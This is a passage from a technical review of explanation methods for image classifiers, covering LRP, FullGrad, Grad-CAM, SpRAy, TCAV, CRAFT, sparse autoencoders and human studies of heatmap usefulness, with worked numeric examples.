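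Srinivas and Fleuret plot both results as curves and print no scores for Grad-CAM, which makes the order of the methods clear but leaves the size of FullGrad's lead uncertain. Both tests also consider only one class per image, so FullGrad's maps could do well by outlining whatever objects were in the photograph. Taking absolute values encourages such outlines.

Some of FullGrad's advantage may come from using many layers rather than from the biases. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* finds that hidden-activity terms, which use a unit's activation in place of its bias, make better maps than bias terms do. On VGG-16, averaging these maps over all the layers except the input worked best, but on ResNet-50 only the top two layers helped. Adding layers therefore doesn't always improve the map, even when the method was designed to use them.

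### Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older way to account for the whole network. It starts with the class score, which it calls the relevance of the output, and divides it among the units of the layer before in proportion to what each contributed. It then repeats the division at every layer until it reaches the pixels. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ its weight to unit j in the next layer, the basic rule is

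Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ · wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ · wₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Each unit j passes on exactly the relevance it receives, so the total is the same at every layer and the relevance of the pixels adds up to the class score. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes this as relevance conservation.

Biases complicate the division of relevance. In the one-pixel network, the output of 3.5 consists of 2.5 from the hidden unit and 1 from the output bias. The hidden unit therefore has a relevance of 2.5, and its sum of 5 consists of 6 from the pixel and −1 from its bias. The pixel receives 6/5 × 2.5 = 3, and the hidden bias receives −0.5. Together with the 1 from the output bias, these are FullGrad's three terms. If a program leaves the biases out of the division, the pixel receives all 3.5, and the total matches the score only because the biases' contributions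 have been assigned to the pixel.

The agreement is expected because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes, the basic rule gives the same result in ReLU networks as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. It is therefore just as noisy. It can also become unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A unit with contributions of 6 and −5.99 has a total of only 0.01, so its inputs receive 600 and −599 times its relevance.

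Other rules tame this in different ways:

- The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator, which damps units with weak or contradictory input. The missing share disappears.
- The γ rule increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing, which favours supporting evidence.
- The z+ rule ignores negative weights altogether. The γ rule approaches it as γ grows, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) shows.

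Take a unit with a relevance of 4 that received contributions of 6 and −2:

| Rule | Share of the positive input | Share of the negative input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| z+ | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Three of the four rules conserve relevance but distribute it differently among the inputs. Conservation fixes only the total relevance, so it can't show that an explanation is right.

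#### Strong localisation, with the right settings

LRP localised well at every depth in Rao and colleagues' comparison, but only with suitable rules. Their main configuration used the ε rule in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in nearly all the convolutional layers and a special rule for the pixels. They then replaced z+ with the γ rule and varied γ. LRP localised poorly when γ was 0.01 or less, particularly at the input, but well when γ was 0.1 or more.

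Their explanation makes the result less impressive. If the convolutional layers pass on relevance only through positive weights, relevance that is positive at the last layer stays positive down to the pixels. The pixel map's localisation then comes largely from the last layer, where the ε rule does well, much like input×gradient. Although relevance passes through every layer, the map leaves out the places where an early layer counted against the class.

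Ignoring negative weights can also give credit to a pixel that has no effect. Let two pixels feed two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the score be h₁ − h₂. Pixel values are never negative here, so the score always equals x₁ and x₂ has no effect. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the score is 1. The z+ rule gives all of it to h₁, then divides it in proportion to the pixel values, 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂. A simpler network that computes ReLU(x₁) gives the same scores, but the rule would give x₁ all the credit. Rao and colleagues show that such constructions can make LRP highlight pixels with no influence, and Sarpong and Commey likewise list avoiding this as a property that LRP doesn't guarantee. The basic rule gets the example right, because the −3 passed back through h₂ cancels the 3 passed back to x₂ through h₁.

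Researchers do not agree on which rules to use. Sarpong and Commey describe γ as a rule for the upper layers, but the composite that Rao and colleagues tested uses γ in the convolutional layers and ε in the fully connected layers above them. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) names the need to tune and mix rules for each dataset as the main problem with these methods.

Tuning a method for localisation doesn't always improve its localisation either. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares attribution methods on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, using 50 images to choose settings and 565 to test them. On VGG-16, the γ settings chosen for localisation put the brightest point on the object in 69.2% of the test images, compared with 79.3% for the settings chosen for faithfulness. On ResNet-50, the settings chosen for localisation did better, but by less than one percentage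 point.

#### Separating one class from another

Starting from the score of a single class doesn't make LRP's maps class-discriminative. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) explain in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that a feature that raises the scores of two classes equally does nothing to distinguish them, yet LRP gives it a large share of either score. In their photographs of zebras with other animals, LRP maps for "zebra" also marked the other animals and parts of the background.

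Contrastive LRP gives every class except the target an equal negative relevance at the output, so that shared features cancel. Iwana and colleagues instead weight each of these classes by its probability. A target class with probability p starts with p(1 − p), and every other class starts with −p times its own probability. If the target is "zebra" and the network gives it 0.6 and "elephant" 0.3, zebra starts with 0.24, elephant starts with −0.18, and the remaining classes share −0.06. The method therefore subtracts more relevance for a likely class, such as elephant, than for an unlikely one.

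The starting values now add up to zero, so the map no longer divides the class score among the pixels. Instead, it shows what favours the zebra over the rival classes, which may well be more useful. Iwana and colleagues found that their method did poorly when the target filled the whole image or only a small part of it, because the rival classes' relevance could overwhelm the target's.

#### The route behind the map

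LRP computes a relevance for every unit from the output back to the input, so a user could check whether the score for "tiger cat" came through an ear detector and which edges fed that detector. This comes closer to explaining how the network reached its answer than any sum of heatmaps does. The usual LRP pictures leave out this information because they show only the relevance of the pixels.

*Playing the Network Backward* measures how much the calculation behind a heatmap can change without the heatmap revealing it. It treats the backward pass as weighted paths from the score to the pixels, and the heatmap shows only where those paths end. On the transformer ViT-B/16, randomising the layers changed the paths by about the maximum the measure could register, but the heatmaps from an LRP-type rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. Similar heatmaps can therefore come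 from very different calculations, even when the method traces every layer.

### Does explaining more layers cost localisation?

Grad-CAM, input×gradient and integrated gradients locate objects well at the last layer and badly at the input. Rao and colleagues therefore suggest there may be a trade-off between how much of the network an attribution explains and how well it localises objects. Their smoothing experiment is the best evidence that this trade-off is not strict.

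They blurred finished maps from integrated gradients and input×gradient, replacing each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. The test was again a 2×2 grid of photographs, 448 pixels wide. On VGG-19, larger blurs gave better localisation, and integrated gradients at the input with a blur 257 pixels wide beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. After blurring, the two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same grids, with the rank correlation between their localisation scores rising from 0.30 to 0.78.

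So a map that covers all the layers of VGG-19 can localise as well as one that explains only the classifier, but it loses its detail in the process. The blur has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, or four cells of the last layer's 28×28 grid, so the blurred map is coarser than the Grad-CAM map it beat. It is precise enough to pick one photograph out of four, but it would not help locate a small nodule on an X-ray.

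Blurring works because the positive and negative values in a noisy pixel map are not random overall. In a network without biases, the input×gradient values add up to the score, so averaging them over a large enough area recovers the balance of evidence there. On VGG-19, positive values collected in the right photograph and negative ones outside it.

Blurring did not systematically improve input×gradient on the networks with batch normalisation, which were the ResNets and a VGG-19 with batch normalisation added, though it still helped integrated gradients on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues believe that batch normalisation centres the values around zero, which scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves the information about what they favour into the biases. FullGrad's decomposition is consistent with this explanation, since input×gradient is only its first term and Srinivas and Fleuret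 found that the hidden biases from batch normalisation are often large. The VGG-19 comparison is good evidence that batch normalisation causes the failure, but it doesn't prove that it does so in the way Rao and colleagues describe.

#### Pointing scores at the same resolution

In the pointing game used in *Playing the Network Backward*, a map scores a hit if any pixel with its highest value lies on the object. A sharp map usually has one such pixel, but a map that colours whole segments of the image may have a thousand, and only one of them needs to lie on the object. To make the comparison fairer, the paper averages every map over the same blocks of 16×16 pixels, so that all the maps are equally coarse.

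| Map | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, equal blocks | VGG-16, original | VGG-16, equal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.959 | 0.830 | 0.920 |
| LRP, γ rule | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.692 | 0.908 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.919 | 0.782 | 0.915 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.635 | 0.743 | 0.770 | 0.860 |
| Pixel gradients | 0.556 | 0.630 | 0.738 | 0.812 |

All five scores rise, partly because a block lands on an object more easily than a single pixel does. More importantly, Grad-CAM's lead over LRP shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.1 on ResNet-50 and from 13.8 to 1.2 on VGG-16. Its lead over SmoothGrad also shrinks. KernelSHAP, which tests the effect of hiding whole segments of the image, instead falls from 0.965 to 0.912 on ResNet-50 and loses first place.

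Resolution explains only part of the gap, however. Pixel gradients stay more than 30 points behind Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, and integrated gradients more than 20. Both methods are noisy, and averaging over 16 pixels smooths out much less of the noise than the blur that Rao and colleagues used.

Results on other measures for ResNet-50 are mixed. LRP with the γ rule placed 71.1% of its map's value inside the object's outline, compared with 66.4% for Grad-CAM. When the researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels, LRP scored 4.53 and Grad-CAM 6.15, where lower is better. But plain pixel gradients also beat Grad-CAM on that test, at 5.91, which suggests that the test favors maps whose highest-ranked pixels are scattered. Grad-CAM's maps were less than half as sensitive as LRP's to small changes in the image (0.292 against 0.633). LRP also had an advantage because the researchers tried 30 candidate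 settings for it but ran Grad-CAM only at its usual layer.

An explanation that covers every layer can therefore still localise the object, if the user accepts either a coarser map or a rule that gives less weight to negative evidence and so leaves out part of the calculation.

### One-layer, fused and whole-network methods compared

The table describes each method in its usual form. A pass is one run through the network, forwards or backwards. On ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.02 seconds per image for pixel gradients, 0.08 for LRP with the γ rule and 1.12 for SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies, so LRP is fast compared with methods that need many passes.

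| Method | Question it answers | Resolution | Class discrimination | Adds up to the score? | Cost | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | Where in this layer is the support for the class? | Last grid, 7×7 in ResNet-50 | Good | No, because of the final ReLU and, in some networks, averaging | One forward pass, part of a backward pass | Layer |
| HiResCAM, last layer | How much did each position in this layer contribute? | Last grid | Good | Yes, apart from the constant term, if only one linear layer follows | Same as Grad-CAM | Layer |
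| LayerCAM, earlier layer | Where in this layer do positive gradients meet strong activations? | Finer grid | Doubtful, because it drops negative gradients | No | Same as Grad-CAM, with a longer backward pass | Layer |
| Winsor-CAM | Where do Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers agree? | Largest grid, with coarse maps enlarged to fit | Untested with two classes in one image | No | One forward and one backward pass | Layers, percentile, average or largest weight |
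| SVD-Fusion CAM | Where is the peak of the evidence for a small object? | Finest grid included | Untested with two classes in one image | No | One forward pass, part of a backward pass, and a matrix decomposition per layer | Grids, their weights, number of gradient patterns |
| Full-gradients, the exact terms | How much of the score came from each pixel and each bias? | Every pixel and every unit | Separate terms for each class | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | None |
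| FullGrad picture | Which regions have large terms, for or against the class? | Pixels, with coarse maps enlarged to fit | Weak, because it drops signs | No | Same as the exact terms, plus enlarging thousands of maps | Processing steps |
| LRP | How does the score divide among the pixels under the chosen rules? | Pixels | Weak unless it subtracts rival classes | Yes, apart from what biases and ε absorb | One forward and one modified backward pass | A rule and its parameters for each kind of layer |
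| Integrated gradients, blurred | What did each area contribute relative to a baseline image? | Pixels before blurring, coarse afterwards | Good on VGG-19 grids | Yes before blurring, relative to the baseline | Typically 20 to 100 forward and backward passes | Baseline, number of steps, width of the blur |

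## Describing what a model has learned across many images

Full-gradients and LRP follow a class score through every layer, but they explain only one prediction for one photograph. Two models that have learned different things can still have identical explanations for that photograph.

Suppose two models each receive a patch of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and compute these scores:

Model A: S = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

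Model B: S = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Model A responds only if the left pixel is brighter than the right, as a detector for one particular outline might, while Model B responds to any contrast, as a detector for rough texture might.

| Patch | Score, model A | Pixel contributions, model A | Score, model B | Pixel contributions, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 and −1 |
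| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 | −1 and 3 |

Neither model has biases, so the contributions add up to the full score. On the first patch, full-gradients and LRP's basic rule give the same result for both models. Model B's second unit is inactive there, and no explanation of that patch can show what the unit does on another patch.

The same happens on real photographs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a map marks a cat's ear, the reason could be the ear's pointed shape or its narrow base.

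Averaging the heatmaps of many photographs doesn't help much in describing what a network has learned. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows heatmaps for a network that recognises ships. The network used the wheelhouse of some ships and the sails or the bow of others, but the average map only marked the centre of the image. Rao and colleagues average maps over many images to test the attribution method rather than to find out what the network has learned. In their 2×2 grids, the photograph that should light up is always in the same place, so the average shows how well the method works.

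### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues make the best case for using Grad-CAM to understand a model's general behaviour. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using an image search engine's top 250 photographs for each word. The network did well on other photographs from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set.

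The Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results used for training, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of photographs per class the same, and retrained the network. It then reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

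A heatmap that highlights the face gives a researcher a hint about which property of the photographs to count, which an accuracy of 82% does not. But it doesn't show that the property was gender, because faces also differ in age, expression and glasses, and the paper includes maps for only three photographs. The errors were more direct evidence that it was gender, and a researcher could have found them by going through the misclassified photographs without any heatmaps.

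The count showed that gender was a useful clue in the training data. A rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for (78 + 93)/2 = 85.5% of the search results. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, the same rule would be right half the time. A network with 82% accuracy on such a set would have to use other evidence too.

Retraining is the strongest evidence, because it changed the suspected cause and the error rate fell from 18% to 10%. But the paper doesn't make clear whether both error rates come from the same test set, and the added photographs may have improved the training data in other ways. Adding the same number of new photographs without changing the gender balance would have controlled for that. The diagnosis is probably right, but the claim about the model in general rests on the errors, the count and the retraining, while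 the maps were valuable because they suggested what to count.

### Clustering heatmaps over a whole dataset

Looking through maps one at a time is slow, and a person can easily miss a pattern that affects only some of the photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, so that they are quick to compare.
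3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which links each map to the ones most like it and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues that the clustering produces. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next indicates well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the few groups that result.

SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps when it was applied to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that is not a neural network. In one group, the heatmaps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other signs of horse riding. In the remaining two, they marked a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags in the collection of 9,963 images.

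Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by cutting the tag out of horse photographs. The classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while that of a neural network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". They call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

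The neural network had also learned to use a flawed cue, the padding around photographs, as evidence for "aeroplane". Software had added the padding to make the photographs square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue, like the sky at the edge of the picture. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without spotting the flaw, but the researchers found it using SpRAy's clusters. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

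That is good evidence that clustering can find what manual inspection misses, but it works best for clues that appear in a consistent place. The source tag formed two groups, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape, although the clue was the same in both. A clue that could appear anywhere, such as a particular fur colour, might not form a group. Two clues in the same place, such as the shape and texture of an ear, could end up in one group.

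Someone still has to inspect the groups for every class. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy with a score for how clearly the groups in each class separate, so that a person can start with the most suspicious classes.

### Testing a concept that the user names

A user can also test whether a particular concept matters to a class, rather than wait for a pattern to emerge. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for this purpose. To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", the user collects one set of photographs of striped things and another of random photographs. The program runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector that points from the random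 side of the classifier's boundary to the striped side.

For each zebra photograph x, the program then computes how the class score S changes when the layer's activations A move slightly in that direction:

D(x) = v · ∂S/∂A

The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with D(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

For example, suppose the layer has two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (1, −0.5), D is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another is (0.5, −1), D is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the same move lowers it. If D is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of D, so a concept that slightly raises the zebra score for every photograph gets a higher TCAV score than one that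 greatly raises it for only half of them.

Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and reject a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

#### A test with a known answer

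To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each one. In one training set the captions were always right, and in the others some were random words. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Its accuracy on photographs without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the picture.

For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

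Kim and colleagues also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, so the result is only weak evidence about Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's coarse patches might show this kind of clue well, because a caption occupies its own part of the image.

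#### What a concept vector may pick up

TCAV showed that the concept "female" mattered to GoogLeNet's class "apron", although gender was not among the network's labels. A user could similarly test whether the concept "woman" matters to the doctor classifier's score for "doctor", which is an example *Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses. The user would then have a measurement over all the photographs of doctors, and would not have to infer the network's use of gender from maps that highlight faces.

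The quality of the measurement depends on the examples. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. A vector for "woman" could similarly pick up long hair or studio lighting if the example photographs share them. The user also has to think of the concept first. Nobody would have tested for a source tag on horse photographs without knowing it was there.

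### Extracting concepts automatically

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, let the network's activations suggest the concepts. Their program collects the images that the model assigns to a class, including the wrong ones, because the aim is to describe the model and not the labels. It cuts each image into crops and records the activations of a chosen layer, averaged over the cells of each feature map. This gives a table **A** with one row per crop and one column per feature map. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

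**A** ≈ **U** · **W**ᵀ

Each column of **W** is a concept, written as a set of weights, one for each feature map. Each row of **U** lists how much of each concept a crop contains. If one concept is (2, 0, 1) and another is (0, 1, 1), a crop with activations (4, 3, 5) contains two units of the first and three of the second. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to one another, which makes them easier to interpret. A person works out what a concept stands for by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

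A concept that makes sense to a person may not matter to the model. The program therefore varies the amounts of the concepts and calculates each one's total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the output that the concept causes, alone and in combination with others. Fel and colleagues prefer this index to TCAV's derivatives, which become noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output.

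In one example from the CRAFT paper, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed where the evidence was but did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts that CRAFT found were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people wear when they clear snow. The training images probably did not include an astronaut's trousers. These concepts are far more informative than a highlighted patch on the astronaut's legs, though the names "dirt" and "ski trousers" are a person's interpretation of the crops.

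CRAFT can also use Grad-CAM to draw a heatmap for each concept. The program takes the gradient of the amount of one concept in the image instead of the gradient of the class score. The resulting heatmap shows where a concept such as ski trousers appears in the image, while the set of crops shows what the concept is.

#### One channel at a time

LRP can make a similar separation. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) treats each channel of a hidden layer as a possible concept and passes relevance back through one channel at a time. Suppose the score for "tiger cat" is 6, and LRP assigns 4 to a channel that responds to ears and 2 to one that responds to stripes. Concept relevance propagation sends the 4 and the 2 back to the pixels separately, producing an ear map and a stripe map, whereas ordinary LRP combines all 6 in a single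 map.

These two maps would distinguish a network that recognises cats by their ears from one that relies on stripes, even if their ordinary heatmaps were alike, but they describe only one photograph. A companion method called relevance maximisation works at the level of the model. It searches a dataset for the images in which a channel was most relevant to the prediction. A person can then judge from many examples what the channel represents.

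### Labelling units and synthesising images

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, attaches names to individual units by comparing them with a collection of photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. The program enlarges a unit's feature map to the size of each photograph and keeps only the places where the unit responds most strongly. For every labelled concept, it then computes the overlap across the whole collection:

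overlap = (area that is both bright and labelled) / (area that is bright, labelled or both)

If a unit is bright over an area of 40, stripes cover 50, and the two areas share 30, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, provided that overlap is above a threshold.

Such a name describes what activates the unit, but not what the network does with it. Ranking named units by their Grad-CAM channel weights, as Selvaraju and colleagues did for the bookstore, shows what the network does with them. But that ranking covers only one photograph, so a claim about bookstores in general would need the same ranking over many bookstore photographs.

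Network Dissection can find only the concepts in its labelled collection. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that newer tools such as CLIP-Dissect and MILAN either need a list of concepts in advance or produce broad descriptions with no location.

Synthesising an image for a class needs no labelled collection. A program starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the class score:

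x ← x + η · ∂S/∂x

where η is a small step size. A well-known picture made in this way for "dumbbell" included an arm holding the weight, which suggested that the network had learned the arm as part of the object. TCAV later supported this with numbers. Using only 30 photographs per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

The dumbbell picture is a finding about the model as a whole, because it doesn't depend on any particular photograph. But it shows only one image that the network scores highly, and doesn't show how often arms affect the answer in practice. An image can also score highly without being recognisable. Kim and colleagues made a network classify essentially random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence. Programs therefore usually add constraints that keep synthesised images smooth or natural, and those constraints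 partly determine what the images show.

### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

Labelling units works poorly when a unit responds to several unrelated things, such as car doors and cat faces, because no single label is correct. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units and store each feature as a particular combination of units, called a direction. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover these directions without labels.

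The autoencoder turns the embedding e of an image patch (its token in a vision transformer) into a longer list z, most of whose entries should be zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from it:

z = σ(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂)

ê = W₂z + b₁

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases to reduce the difference between e and ê and, in the basic version, to keep the entries of z small. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. For example, the embedding (3, 4) uses two units, but a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 describes it completely.

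This procedure does not ensure that a person can understand the features. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three autoencoder types, three vision models and three image collections. All rebuilt the embeddings well, with R² (the share of variation they reproduce) between 0.89 and 0.99.

To measure how understandable the features were, they adapted a test from research on language models. A captioning model describes each square of a 4×4 grid laid over each image. They give a language model the captions and feature strengths for five images that activate the feature strongly, and it generates an explanation of what the feature stands for. It then uses this explanation to predict the feature's strength in every square of ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between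 the predicted and actual strengths, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

The average scores of the 27 autoencoders ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Randomly shuffling the captions lowered one autoencoder's score from 0.35 to about zero, so the test measures more than chance. But a low score may also come from poor captions, since a caption can omit the detail that activates the feature.

Sixteen people tried the same task on two features. They averaged 0.51 on a feature that responded to branches, where the language model scored 0.66, and 0.63 on one that responded to water, where the model scored 0.88. Across 14 images, the people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

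More worryingly, common measures of an autoencoder's interpretability did not correlate with this score or, in most cases, with one another. The correlations between sparsity and the near-independence of a dictionary's directions were even the opposite of what the theory predicts. A researcher could therefore pick the best autoencoder by one measure and get a poor one by another. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite several papers from 2025 and 2026 that find the learned features fragile or unstable.

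*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a feature may activate on a set of similar-looking images without affecting the model's behaviour. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the feature and observing the output, just as pasting the source tag onto the Ferrari tested the effect of the tag.

### Many of these methods need a layer too

Looking at many images doesn't remove the need to choose a layer.

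| Method | Does the user choose a layer? |
|---|---|
| SpRAy | Not with LRP maps of the pixels, but yes if the maps come from Grad-CAM |
| TCAV | Yes |
| CRAFT | Yes, for the first set of concepts, with earlier layers for unclear ones |
| Concept relevance propagation | Yes, the layer whose channels count as concepts |
| Network Dissection | Yes, the layer whose units get names |
| Synthesised images | Not for a class score, but yes for a hidden unit |
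| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, the layer whose activations they rebuild |

The choice of layer can change TCAV's result. Kim and colleagues ran TCAV at every layer of GoogLeNet and found that stripes already influenced "zebra" in earlier layers, while a racial concept influenced "ping-pong ball" more strongly towards the output. Simple concepts such as colours were easy to detect throughout the network, but objects and people were easier to detect in later layers. If a concept seems not to matter at one layer, the network may represent it at another.

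Later layers merge different things that belong to the same class, so a concept found there may be a confusing mixture. CRAFT takes the 10% of image crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which can split it into clearer parts. This gives a hierarchy of concepts across several layers, but someone still has to choose the starting layer and decide which concepts are unclear.

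TCAV produces one number per layer, so its results are easier to compare across layers than heatmaps are. But even TCAV scores for every layer don't explain the whole network, because they don't show how the stripes detected in one layer contribute to the features of the next.

### Whether heatmaps help people predict a model

If heatmaps teach people what a model has learned, people who have seen them should be better at predicting its answers on new images. The original human studies of Grad-CAM looked at telling classes apart and at trust, but did not test this.

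Colin and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's answers. Participants saw five images with the model's answers and, depending on their group, a heatmap for each. They then guessed the model's answers on seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the procedure twice. One group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking places that had nothing to do with the model. Each person was in only one group. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three scenarios.

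In the first scenario, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used two families of plants whose leaves are hard for a layperson to tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third scenarios, half of the model's answers were wrong, so participants could not reliably predict them just by identifying the animal. The table gives the accuracy of participants' guesses after their third round of training.

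| Scenario | No heatmaps | Unrelated maps | Grad-CAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.1% (occlusion) |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 62.6% (input×gradient) |

Grad-CAM was the best of the six methods tested on huskies and wolves. After only five examples, people with Grad-CAM maps guessed right 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without heatmaps. The participants applied what they had learned to new images, which is strong evidence that one-layer maps can teach people something about a model in general. They learned it by combining many maps, and the clue was in a different place from the animal.

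Three pixel-based methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) helped on the leaves, but Grad-CAM's small advantage there was not statistically significant. Its coarse grid may have been a handicap because leaf veins and margins are fine details. No method helped significantly on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues looked for the reason and found that faithfulness, measured by deleting the highlighted pixels, did not predict which methods were useful. Some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful. The visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. Snow and grass look different, so showing where the evidence lies is nearly enough to identify it. But the ears of two kinds of fox look alike, so highlighting a patch of the ear doesn't show which detail matters. This explanation fits the results well, but there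 were only three scenarios, and other differences between the scenarios could also be responsible.

#### Recognising a wrong answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested a related skill, judging whether a single prediction is correct. The team was different from the one behind TCAV. Its 19 studies had 50 participants each and covered Grad-CAM and three methods built into specially designed networks. Most of the images showed birds that laypeople find hard to identify, and the researchers hid the species names.

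In one task, participants saw a prediction with its heatmap and said whether they believed it. In another, they saw heatmaps for four possible species and picked the correct one. In a third, they picked the species that the model had chosen. The results for Grad-CAM on birds were as follows:

| Task | Model right | Model wrong | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 50% |
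| Picked the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% | 25% |
| Picked the model's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% | 25% |

People believed the model's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. The 71.2% looks much better and was the highest score of the four methods, but people may have achieved it by recognising the heatmap of the class the model scored highest, without any sense of whether the model was right. When the model is right, its answer and the correct species are the same option. When it was wrong, people could still pick out its answer about half the time but were no better than chance at finding the correct species.

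On ImageNet photographs, scores for picking the correct class were lower when the model was right (51.2%) and slightly higher when it was wrong (30.0%). How well a heatmap matched the object was almost unrelated to how much people trusted the prediction, so better localisation would probably not have helped them spot errors.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding values that some models use in their decisions. These objections mainly concern methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples, and they matter less for the Grad-CAM tasks, in which people chose among four heatmaps. A more relevant limit is that the participants were not bird experts, and an expert might notice that a map marks the wrong part of a bird.

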